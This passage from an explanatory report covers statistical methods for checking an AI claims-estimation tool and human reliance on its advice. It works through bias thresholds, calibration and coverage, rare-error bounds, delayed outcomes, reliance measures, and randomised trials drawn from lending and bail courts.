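A bias of −£1,200 on five claims could easily be due to chance. The insurer therefore has to choose the threshold and the sample size together. Suppose the tool's errors have a standard deviation of £12,000, as in the burst-pipe example, and the insurer investigates if the average estimate is more than £3,000 too low.

With 16 claims, the standard error is £3,000. A tool with no bias would then trigger an investigation about 16% of the time, and a tool whose figures were on average £6,000 too low would fail to trigger one just as often. With 100 claims, the standard error falls to £1,200 and both risks drop below 1%. These figures assume that the averages follow a bell curve, which might not hold if a few claims are enormous.

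Checking more often creates more false alarms. If the insurer tests a new batch of claims every month and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The insurer could require stronger evidence each month, or use methods for continuous monitoring that remain valid however often it checks. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) describes these methods.

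The insurer should also decide in advance what it will do if the average shortfall crosses the threshold. It might correct the price table, limit the tool to certain kinds of claim, or switch it off until someone finds the cause. A manager who chooses the threshold after seeing an average shortfall of £3,400 can justify setting it at £3,500 to avoid acting.

### Calibration and coverage

A tool that gives a 70% chance that a claim will cost less than £50,000 is well calibrated if about 70 of every 100 such claims do. For ranges, the equivalent test is coverage:

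coverage = number of outcomes inside their ranges / number of outcomes.

Suppose the tool gives an 80% range for each of 200 claims, and 130 of the final costs fall inside. Coverage is 65%, when it should have been close to 80%, or 160 claims. If the ranges really had an 80% chance of containing the cost, the standard error would be

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.028.

The shortfall of 15 percentage points is about five times that, so chance is not a plausible explanation if the claims are independent. If a single storm caused most of them, the evidence would be much weaker.

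Shortfalls like this occur in practice. The 80% ranges of the forecasting model in *TinyCast* (2026) contained 68% of outcomes on a standard set of forecasting tests. Hobor and colleagues found a much larger shortfall when language models wrote their own ranges. Their 95% ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and setting. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are about a year old. Widening the ranges by the conformal method mostly brought coverage close to 95% on answers the researchers had not used for the correction. An insurer should likewise test corrected ranges on claims it did not use to correct them.

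If coverage were the only measure, a tool could score well by predicting that every claim will cost between nothing and £1 million. Epstein and colleagues used a score that penalises both wide ranges and outcomes that fall outside them. For a 90% range, the score is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the range, and lower is better. If a claim costs £55,000, a range of £40,000 to £60,000 scores 20,000, which is better than the 42,000 scored by a range of £33,000 to £75,000. If the claim costs £80,000, the narrow range scores 420,000 and the wide one 142,000.

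Ranges with good average coverage can also fail for particular groups. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) reports that a model's 95% ranges for birth rates had about the right coverage on average. The ranges contained every observation in 57% of the populations, but fewer than 80% of observations in 6% of them. An insurer's ranges might likewise be too wide for kitchen fires and too narrow for factory fires. It is sensible to check coverage separately for easy and hard cases, because *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest.

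The period a demand forecast covers also matters. *Phorecaster365* (2026), which describes a system for forecasting drug sales, distinguishes the chance that sales fall within the forecast range on a given day from the chance that they do so on all 30 days. If each day's range had a 90% chance of containing sales and the days were independent, sales would stay within the range on all 30 days only about 4% of the time. A manager who orders a month's stock needs a range for the month's total sales.

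### Looking for rare serious errors

The average error can be small even when a few estimates are seriously wrong. The insurer might define a serious error as an estimate below half the final cost, then check a random sample of settled claims for such errors.

Suppose it checks 300 and finds none. If serious errors occur at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact limit:

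95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 300 claims the bound is about 1%. The insurer can therefore say that serious errors probably affect fewer than 1% of claims, which could still mean almost 20 of its 2,000 claims a year. It would need about 3,000 clean cases, or a year and a half of claims, to support "below 0.1%". Drug-safety researchers call this the rule of three, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* it also applies to subgroups. If only 30 of the 300 claims involved commercial buildings, the bound for those is about 10%.

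The rule holds only if reviewers recognise every serious error they see. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers not to rely on a finding of zero events until they have asked how thoroughly researchers looked for them. If the insurer's reviewers catch only half of the serious errors, finding none in 300 claims supports an upper bound of about 2% on the serious error rate.

Better tools need larger samples because they produce fewer failures to count. *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare, calculates the sample size needed for a 95% upper limit that is expected to be a tenth above the true rate. It is 5,711 cases if the true rate is 5%, and 29,799 if it is 1%. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used a million tests to estimate how often language models fail on variations of one school mathematics problem. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the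 time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 0.061%. A sample of 300 would most likely have shown no failures for either.

The alternative is to look harder where errors are likely. Suppose 200 of the year's 2,000 claims are unusual in some way, such as a very large building or a wide gap between the tool's estimate and the handler's. A reviewer checks 150 of these and 150 of the other 1,800, and finds 12 serious errors in the first group and one in the second. Scaling each group up gives

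(12/150 × 200) + (1/150 × 1,800) = 16 + 12 = 28 serious errors,

or 1.4% of claims. Dividing 13 errors by 300 claims would have given 4.3%, because the sample contains far too many unusual claims. The second group's figure rests on a single error, so it is very uncertain, but leaving that group out would hide every serious error on claims that looked ordinary.

Auditors can also use a sample to estimate the chance of meeting a kind of error it missed. If six kinds of error each turn up exactly once in 300 claims, the chance that the next claim will show a new kind is roughly 6/300, or 2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) tests upper limits for this chance.

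### Claims that close early

An insurer that wants results quickly will start with the claims that have already closed. These are often smaller, because large claims need more investigation and more often end in court. Okine and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.49 between the final cost of a claim and the time it took to settle.

Suppose the tool estimates about £40,000 for each of 100 similar claims. Sixty close within six months, at an average of £38,000, and the other 40 close later at an average of £55,000. After six months the tool seems to be £2,000 too high. Once all the claims have closed, their average cost is

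0.6 × £38,000 + 0.4 × £55,000 = £44,800,

so the tool was really £4,800 too low. An insurer that lowered its estimates after six months would have made the reserves worse. In simulations by Okine and colleagues, a forecasting model that ignored the link between size and settlement time underestimated outstanding payments by 21% to 26%. One that allowed for the link was within about 1%.

If the delay is unrelated to the cost or the tool's advice, the claims that close early are a fair sample and the results are late but not distorted, as *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains. The insurer can check this on older claims by comparing the costs of those that closed early with the costs of those that closed late.

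If the costs do differ, the insurer should group claims by the month they opened and wait until nearly all the claims in each group have closed. It can learn something sooner by comparing groups at the same age. If last year's claims also looked £2,000 too high after six months but ended up £4,800 too low, the same early result this year may also be misleading. Waiting won't reveal outcomes that the decision itself hides, such as whether an applicant who was refused a loan would have repaid it.

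### Substitutes for the outcome

While the insurer waits, it can watch the tool's inputs for changes. Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 card transactions, with fraud labels withheld for 30 to 180 days. The checks detected every simulated change in the mix of transactions. They missed changes where the mix stayed the same but the fraud occurred in different transactions. The burst-pipe error is of this second kind, since only repair prices had changed.

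Checks on a model's inputs and checks on its outcomes can both fail to show that the model has got worse. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), checks on the inputs of a mental-health model gave occasional alarms that were unrelated to how much had really changed. An alarm based on outcomes went off soon after the model got worse if outcomes were available immediately, but with realistic delays it never went off during the simulation.

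The insurer therefore needs some stand-in for the final cost. It could ask an experienced adjuster to estimate a sample of claims again without seeing the tool's advice or the recorded reserve. This brings in knowledge that the tool lacks, but the adjuster makes errors too. If the tool's typical error is £13,700, the adjuster's is £12,000 and the two are unrelated, the typical gap between their estimates will be

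√(13,700² + 12,000²) ≈ £18,200.

Treating the adjuster's judgement as correct would make the tool look a third worse than it is. If the adjuster and the tool both overlook the same rise in prices, the tool will look better than it is. Testing adjusters on settled claims they have not seen would show how much to trust their judgement.

The current reserve is a poor substitute, even though it is already in the system, because the tool has influenced it. On the burst-pipe claim, the tool's £34,000 is £1,000 below the recorded reserve of £35,000 but £6,000 below a good estimate. Reserves may also go out of date. *From Chain-Ladder to Individual Claims Reserving* (2026) found that adjusters' estimates improved predictions for recent claims but helped less with older ones, possibly because adjusters had stopped updating those estimates.

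A second calculation can catch the fault if it uses different information. Multiplying the damaged area by the rates on last month's invoices would show that the price table is out of date. A second AI model that reads the same table would repeat the mistake.

Software can also extract early outcomes from documents. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system in which a language model reads radiologists' reports and compares their diagnoses with those of an imaging model. Staff then inspect the disagreements. The language model can misread a report, so someone also has to check a sample of the agreements.

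Settled claims provide test cases with known answers, and the insurer can run hundreds of them through the tool in an afternoon. It must give the tool each file as it stood on the day of the original estimate, since a later invoice would reveal the answer. The tool must also not have been trained on those claims. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) reduced this risk for language models by using questions that closed at least 19 months after the models' stated knowledge cutoffs. A tool with last year's price table would also do very well on last year's claims, even though its prices were out of date, so the insurer must use the most recent settled claims available and adjust their costs to today's prices.

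### Retesting after changes

Validation before launch covers only the version of the tool that was tested. The insurer may later edit the prompt or connect a new data source, and the supplier may replace the model. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on said they struggled to keep up with suppliers' rapid releases. They also saw a need for performance baselines, with thresholds for how far a system's performance may depart from them before someone reviews it.

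Small changes to how a model is set up can greatly affect its accuracy. Hobor and colleagues found that moving GPT-5.2 from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting cut its median error from 71% to 37%, while the same change made almost no difference to Claude Opus 4.5. In a smaller, preliminary test, access to web search raised the median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 140% and that of Gemini 3 Pro by 77%. GPT-5.2 seemed to improve with search, although that could have been chance. An insurer that switched on search could not have predicted the effect from the model's name.

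The insurer can test each change without waiting a year by running the old and new versions on the same settled claims and comparing the two estimates for each claim. This removes most of the noise. If errors have a standard deviation of £12,000, the difference in average error between two separate groups of 100 claims has a standard error of about £1,700. If both versions estimate the same 100 claims and the differences between their estimates have a standard deviation of £3,000, the standard error is £300. The paired comparison would therefore detect a £1,000 shift in average error that a comparison of separate groups would probably miss.

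An insurer could check for changes the supplier has not announced by running the same 50 old claims through the tool every week and seeing whether the estimates change by more than they usually do between runs. It would still need to compare estimates with new invoices to catch changes in prices.

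## Measuring whether people rely on the advice well

Once the insurer knows how accurate the tool is, it can ask whether its handlers follow the tool on the right claims. The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of cases in which staff depart from the tool's recommendation. The same rate can come from very good or very bad decisions. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, consider a tool that is right in seven out of ten yes-or-no cases and staff who follow it in seven. All ten decisions are right if the three overrides fall on the tool's three mistakes, but only four are right if they all fall on correct recommendations. Staff who could not tell good advice from bad would be right 58% of the time on average.

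The override rate also depends on how often staff agreed with the tool before seeing its advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance from a case where the person had already reached the tool's answer. Suppose a handler initially disagrees with the tool on 100 of 1,000 claims and overrides it on ten of those 100. The override rate is 1% of all claims but 10% of the disagreements, and only the second figure measures how the handler treats advice that differs from their own view.

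### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, distinguish following a tool too often or too rarely from following it in the wrong cases. They start with the reliance level, which they measure only in cases where the tool's recommendation differs from the person's first judgement.

Suppose claims handlers must predict whether a claim will cost more than £50,000, and a tool recommends an answer. The handlers and the tool disagree on 100 claims. Since there are only two possible answers, either the handler or the tool is right on each of these claims.

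| Kind of claim | Disagreements | Tool right | Handler right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 70 | 56 (80%) | 14 (20%) |
| Unusual | 30 | 6 (20%) | 24 (80%) |
| All | 100 | 62 | 38 |

The baseline is the result of always following whichever of the two is right more often, which here is the tool, with 62 correct answers. The benchmark is the best result anyone could expect by choosing case by case with the information available at the time. To reach it, a handler would follow the tool on routine claims and their own judgement on unusual ones, and get 56 + 24 = 80 right. The best reliance level is therefore 70%, and choosing well can add at most 18 correct decisions to the tool's 62.

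Now suppose that two teams each follow the tool in 90 of the 100 cases, so both over-rely on it. In the first team, all ten overrides fall on unusual claims. The expected number of correct decisions is

(70 × 0.8) + (20 × 0.2) + (10 × 0.8) = 56 + 4 + 8 = 68.

In the second team, all ten fall on routine claims:

(60 × 0.8) + (30 × 0.2) + (10 × 0.2) = 48 + 6 + 2 = 56.

Both teams have an override rate of 10%, but the first does better than the tool alone and the second does worse.

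The first team's 68 is also the best result possible for anyone who follows the tool in 90 cases. Guo and colleagues use this figure to divide the shortfall in two:

reliance loss = (benchmark − best result at the team's reliance level) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (best result at the team's reliance level − actual result) / (benchmark − baseline).

The second team has a reliance loss and a discrimination loss of 12 decisions each, or 0.67 each after dividing by 18. The two fractions add up to more than 1 because the team falls below the baseline. The first team has the same reliance loss and no discrimination loss.

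A manager who saw only that both teams over-relied on the tool might tell them to override it more often. If the first team made 30 overrides, all on unusual claims, it would reach the benchmark of 80. If the second team made 30, all on routine claims, its expected score would fall from 56 to 44, even though its reliance level would now be exactly right.

Guo and colleagues found a similar problem when they reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Participants did follow it too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of their loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

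In another experiment, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and the AI was so much better than they were that the benchmark barely exceeded the baseline. Such a task is a poor test of whether people can improve on a tool. It also makes the normalised losses hard to interpret, because the calculation divides by a number close to zero. Even so, in the reanalysis, telling people the AI's accuracy led to about the same reliance loss as highlighting influential words, but less discrimination loss.

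### The trouble with hindsight

Many researchers define good reliance as accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Guo and colleagues reject this definition, partly because it can lead to contradictory conclusions. In several experiments, people helped by an AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they followed the AI's advice too little. But under this definition, most of their losses came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they followed it too much.

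The definition also does not distinguish between two problems. A handler may misjudge how often the tool is right overall, or may know that figure but be unable to tell which claims the tool is likely to get wrong. Publishing the tool's accuracy could fix the first problem without fixing the second. The definition also counts all mistakes equally, whether the tool was slightly or far more likely than the handler to be right.

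A handler following the best policy in the 100-claim example would still fail this test 20 times, by accepting 14 wrong recommendations on routine claims and rejecting six right ones on unusual claims. No handler could have avoided those errors with the information available.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make the same objection using two loan applications that are identical in every recorded detail. An AI predicts that both borrowers will repay, but one defaults. By the usual definition, the lender was right to follow the advice in one case and wrong in the other, although the lender could not have told them apart beforehand. Fok and Weld would instead judge reliance by whether the person went with whichever could be expected to do better, the AI or their own judgment, an idea that Guo and colleagues turn into a calculation.

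However, people can rely on AI advice well and still make bad decisions. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, two people use an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both can always tell when it is right, so they follow it only then and otherwise use their own judgement. Alone, one person is right 80% of the time and the other 50%. With the AI, they are right 82% and 55% of the time.

### Measures that disagree

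Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance and eight under-reliance. Ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance, a pair of measures that *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out for yes-or-no tasks:

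relative AI reliance = cases where the person switched to the right answer / cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept the right answer / cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Applied to the 100 claims, they give these expected results.

| | Correct decisions | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
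|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 80 | 90% | 63% |
| Always follow the tool | 62 | 100% | 0% |
| First team | 68 | 97% | 21% |
| Second team | 56 | 87% | 5% |

Ranking by relative AI reliance alone would put blind acceptance first and the first team above the best policy. Using both measures avoids that mistake, but doesn't settle what to do when one rises and the other falls. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), for example, explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on the features the AI used, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. Whether the gain is worth the loss depends on how often the AI is right and how serious each kind of mistake is.

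A combined score can hide the same trade-off. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised a score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not detectably differ between right and wrong advice. If a tool is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will tend to raise such a score, even if they are no better at spotting its errors.

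Researchers also define the terms for reliance differently. Raees and Papangelis describe three views of reliance. Suppose a handler starts with the wrong answer, sees the right one from the tool and switches. This is appropriate reliance in one view, correct AI reliance in another and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third. If the handler and the tool are both wrong from the start and the handler changes nothing, this counts as over-reliance in the first view, but the second leaves the case out because the advice may have had no influence. An insurer therefore can't compare its over-reliance rate with a published one until it has checked which cases each includes.

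*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports several measures side by side, including the share of initial disagreements that end in a correct decision. That share would be 68% for the first team and 56% for the second, which shows that they differ but not why. Only five of the 22 experiments in the review reported this share.

### What the method requires

A reviewer needs the decision record to show the handler's first judgement in order to tell where the handler and the AI disagreed and how well the handler would have done alone. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) instead uses a model of how people decide without assistance to help predict how they decide with it. An insurer could build a similar model from claims that staff handled before the tool arrived. But the model would give only the probability that a handler would have approved a claim, and handlers may have changed since then.

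The reviewer also needs to know the outcomes. In a yes-or-no disagreement, one final cost settles who was right.

Finally, the method needs enough cases to separate skill from luck. If the reviewer treated each of the 100 claims as its own kind, the benchmark would be 100 instead of 80, because with hindsight the reviewer knows every right answer. The handlers would then seem to have missed 20 correct decisions that nobody could have made except by chance. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar cases, and use data held back from the grouping to check that the groups are not too fine. They treat the result as a lower limit for the benchmark and the hindsight figure as an upper limit. They also recalculate everything on repeated random samples of the records to see how much the results vary.

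In the example, chance alone gives each team's score a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4. The expected gap of 12 between the teams has a standard error of √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7, so 100 disagreements per team are barely enough to tell the teams apart. With 400 disagreements each, the expected gap would be more than four times its standard error. If handlers and the tool disagree on one claim in ten, getting 400 disagreements takes about 4,000 claims per team.

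If past claims have shown that the tool does badly on unusual cases, a reviewer at the insurer can, without waiting for the final costs, check whether this month's overrides were on those cases.

### How asking first changes the answer

Asking for a first judgement can change the behaviour the insurer wants to measure. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and asked which of 33 findings were present in each. Eleven saw an AI's assessment alongside the image. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the assessment and could revise their diagnosis.

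When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its assessment from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who gave their own answer first. On findings where experts usually agree, radiologists who answered first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) but less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 90% and 91%, and the AI alone scored 94%. With so few participants, these small differences could easily be due to chance.

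The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's diagnoses revised only about 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's. Their final diagnoses still matched the AI's on 89% of findings, mostly because both had marked a finding as absent. Measuring only agreement would therefore have suggested heavy reliance, even though the radiologists rarely changed their diagnoses. They also rated the AI as less useful than the other group did, though both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

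Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on their own first answer. In an experiment on predicting re-arrest that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people who answered before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss, meaning they followed the AI closer to the right amount. Their discrimination loss was slightly higher, so they were no better at choosing when to follow it.

An insurer could ask handlers for a first judgement, before they see the tool's estimate, on a random half of its claims and compare final decisions across the two halves. If the decisions differ, the reliance measured in that half does not describe how handlers behave when they aren't asked for a first judgement. The insurer should also check for careless first judgements, because a handler who types an arbitrary figure just to see the estimate will seem to have made a large error that the advice corrected.

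### From yes-or-no answers to amounts

A handler who first estimates £40,000, receives advice of £48,400 and settles on £46,300 has adopted neither figure. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which assumes a choice between two recommendations, may not suit such cases. Only one of the 22 experiments in the review asked for numerical values. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), studies of AI reliance surged around 2020 and typically used models that predict a fixed label, so researchers could treat reliance as accepting or rejecting an answer.

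The reviewer can still adapt the two losses to amounts by replacing the reliance level with the average weight of advice, and the number of correct decisions with a measure of error. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) offers a basis for this by defining the value of advice as how much it would reduce expected loss if someone used it in the best possible way. People may get less than this value if they give the advice too much or too little weight.

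Suppose 70% of claims are routine and 30% unusual, and that the errors of handler and tool are unbiased and unrelated.

| | Routine claims | Unusual claims |
|---|---|---|
| Handler's typical error | £15,000 | £10,000 |
| Tool's typical error | £5,000 | £12,250 |
| Best weight of advice | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The best weights average (0.7 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.4) = 0.75. Handlers who give the tool a weight of 0.75 on every claim therefore have no reliance loss. Their typical error is about £6,800, which is lower than the tool's £7,900. If they used the best weight for each kind of claim, their typical error would be £5,800, so the whole difference between £6,800 and £5,800 is discrimination loss.

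Once software had the handler's first estimate, it could apply a weight of 0.75 to every claim as well as the handler could. So for amounts, the insurer might use £6,800 as the baseline and test whether handlers do better than a fixed formula. It should also check any formula it copies. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review, for example, swaps the numerator and denominator in the weight of advice, which would turn the handler's 0.75 into 1.33.

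People who receive AI advice can fall well short of what it makes possible. In an experiment analysed in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), an AI's predictions contained about 65% of the total possible information value for the task. The decisions of people working without the AI contained about 15%, and those of people who could see its predictions contained about 30%.

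### Trust surveys and observed reliance

Asking staff how much they trust the tool doesn't measure how much they rely on it, even if an organisation has no first judgements or outcomes to use instead, because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. A handler with 40 claims waiting may accept figures they distrust, and one who trusts the tool may still override it on a claim they know well. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also affects decisions.

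What people say about AI advice is related to how much they rely on it, but not closely enough for one measure to replace the other. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was 0.43, so their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from an AI, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance.

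Some surveys ask about future behaviour instead. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compared a dashboard with a chatbot for industrial tasks, measured "intended reliance", meaning participants' stated willingness to use the system for later decisions. This measure could help an organisation predict whether staff will open a tool, but it can't show whether they will reject a bad recommendation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore calls for measuring performance and recovery from errors as well as confidence and trust ratings.

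Low trust may even be a good sign. In the study of varied explanations, people who used the underlying evidence in their decisions reported relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations reported relying on it more. If claims handlers behave the same way, a manager who tries to raise trust scores could discourage the people who check the file.

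## Testing whether the tool improves decisions

A handler's first judgement, recorded before the advice appears, may differ from what they would have decided without the tool, because someone who expects advice may read the file less carefully. To find out whether the tool improves decisions, the insurer has to compare decisions made with it to decisions made without it.

### Why accurate advice may not help

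*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, separates three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether judges decide better when they see its advice. A tool that predicts well, and better than judges do, can still fail to improve their decisions if they disregard its advice.

Advice can also be accurate but irrelevant to the decision. Suppose the insurer sends a surveyor to every claim likely to cost more than £25,000. Raising an estimate from £40,000 to £48,400 doesn't change that decision, however accurate the new figure is. The tool may also repeat what handlers already knew from the file, or improve some decisions and make as many others worse.

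Even a large change in behaviour need not mean better decisions. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) studied a court system where bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. This fits the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because a judge who follows it is blamed less if things go wrong. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, but the rate of misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed.

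### Before-and-after comparisons

The obvious test is to compare results before and after the tool arrived. Suppose the insurer's average reserving error falls from £14,000 to £12,000 in the tool's first year. Handlers' errors average £8,000 on simple claims and £20,000 on complex ones in both years, but the share of complex claims falls from a half to a third:

before: (1/2 × £8,000) + (1/2 × £20,000) = £14,000

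after: (2/3 × £8,000) + (1/3 × £20,000) = £12,000.

The tool had no effect, and the whole improvement came from easier claims. Hiring experienced handlers or sending the largest claims to a specialist team could produce the same improvement.

Season and workload also affect decisions. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) examined how caseworkers in St. Louis assigned homeless households to shelters or transitional housing. The researchers inferred a standard assignment rule from the records and counted departures from it as overrides. Override rates peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year, and caseworkers shifted overrides towards a type of housing when places in it became free. An organisation that launched a tool at the start of its financial year could easily mistake a seasonal rise in overrides for a reaction to the tool.

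Much of the evidence on risk scores has this weakness. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending after courts adopted risk tools. The meta-analysis rated more than half of the studies at serious risk of bias and considered the overall evidence weak.

### Selective outcomes

A further difficulty in lending is that the lender learns whether approved applicants repay, but never whether refused applicants would have. These outcomes are selective, because the lender's decision determines which ones anyone can see.

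Suppose a tool estimates that each of 100 applicants has a 10% risk of default. Loan officers approve 70 of them, and seven default, so the estimate looks right. The officers refused the other 30 because they noticed risks the tool didn't account for, such as an employer about to close. If 12 of those 30 would have defaulted, the true rate for the whole group was 19%. An auditor who assumes that refused applicants would have defaulted at the same rate as approved ones with the same score will miss this error, because the assumption ignores what the officers noticed.

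The default rate among approved applicants is also a poor measure of the officers' decisions. Officers could lower it by refusing everyone they had the slightest doubt about, including many people who would have repaid.

### Randomising who sees the advice

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) sets out a design that deals with much of this problem. The organisation computes the tool's advice for every case but decides at random whether to show it. A person makes every final decision. Researchers can then compare the decisions people make alone, the decisions they make with the advice, and the decisions the tool would have made alone.

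Suppose a lender randomly divides 2,000 applicants into two equal groups.

| | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 630 | 660 |
| Approved and defaulted | 70 | 60 |
| Refused, outcome unknown | 300 | 280 |

The lender makes a mistake when it approves someone who defaults or refuses someone who would have repaid. It can count the first kind of mistake directly, and showing the advice reduced that count by 10.

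The lender can't observe the second kind of mistake, but it can still work out how much the number changed. Randomisation makes the number of applicants who would repay if approved, R, about the same in both groups. The officers wrongly refused R − 630 applicants without the advice and R − 660 with it, a difference of 30 whatever R is. Counting both kinds, showing the advice therefore prevented 40 mistakes per 1,000 applicants, even though the lender doesn't know either group's total.

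That difference is still uncertain because of chance, though not because of hidden outcomes. The reduction of 4 percentage points has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the lender would need roughly four times as many applicants to be confident that the advice helped. The calculation also weights both kinds of mistake equally, but a lender can give defaults more weight.

The design gives only a range for how the AI alone would compare with the officers. Suppose the tool would have approved 750 applicants in each group. Where the advice was hidden, the officers approved 60 applicants whom the tool would have refused. Of these, 40 repaid and 20 defaulted, so the tool would have made 20 more mistakes on them than the officers did. The officers also refused 110 applicants whom the tool would have approved. The tool would have made 110 fewer mistakes on this group if all of them would have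 repaid, and 110 more if none would have. Overall, the tool could have made anywhere from 90 fewer mistakes than the officers to 130 more.

The other group narrows this range. Officers who saw the advice approved 690 of the 750 applicants the tool chose, and 640 of those repaid. In the first group, only 590 of the tool's choices were approved and repaid, so at least 50 of the 110 refused applicants would have repaid too, apart from sampling error. The worst case for the tool is then 30 more mistakes instead of 130. The range is narrower still when people and the tool agree more often.

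The method rests on several assumptions:

- The lender shows the advice at random, and every case has some chance of being in either group. Without randomisation, researchers must assume that the recorded facts explain any relevant difference between the groups.
- The advice affects the outcome only through the decision. This fails if an officer tells an applicant about a poor score and the applicant then behaves differently. It could also fail if the advice led officers to charge a higher interest rate on a loan they would have approved anyway.
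- Advice on one case does not affect decisions on others.

Researchers using this method do not have to assume that the recorded data explain officers' decisions, a considerable advantage when officers act on things they never write down. But the method scores each decision only by what would have happened after an approval or, in court, a release. If a judge demands bail from someone who would reoffend either way, the decision counts as correct even though the bail did not prevent the offence.

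### The court trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to their own trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a promise to return or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to produce scores that predict whether the person will miss court or be arrested again, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers randomised whether the judge saw it in 1,891 first-arrest cases.

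Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it more often. Decisions differed from it in about 30% of cases when it was hidden and 24% when it was shown. But the share of cases with cash bail stayed at about 25%, and the rate of mistaken decisions did not change detectably. In an earlier version of the analysis, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found no significant improvement for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

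Following the score alone would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions did, since the score recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases. Whether that makes it worse overall depends on how serious each mistake is. For new crimes, the judge's decisions were clearly better only if unnecessary bail counted at least 1.78 times as much as a release followed by a new crime. For violent crimes, the threshold was 0.35. At lower weights, the results were inconclusive. Llama 3, an older language model, was also harsher than the judge when the researchers gave it the same facts.

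These are interim results from about 40% of the cases in the trial, and Grimon and Mills (2026) point out in *Better Together?* that the trial evaluated only one judge. The data could also help a court decide when to show the advice. The best simple rule showed it only for people with relatively high scores and a warning of violence, but reduced the rate of mistakes by only about one percentage point.

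### Judges who override

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release, 54% of recommendations to detain, and 18% overall.

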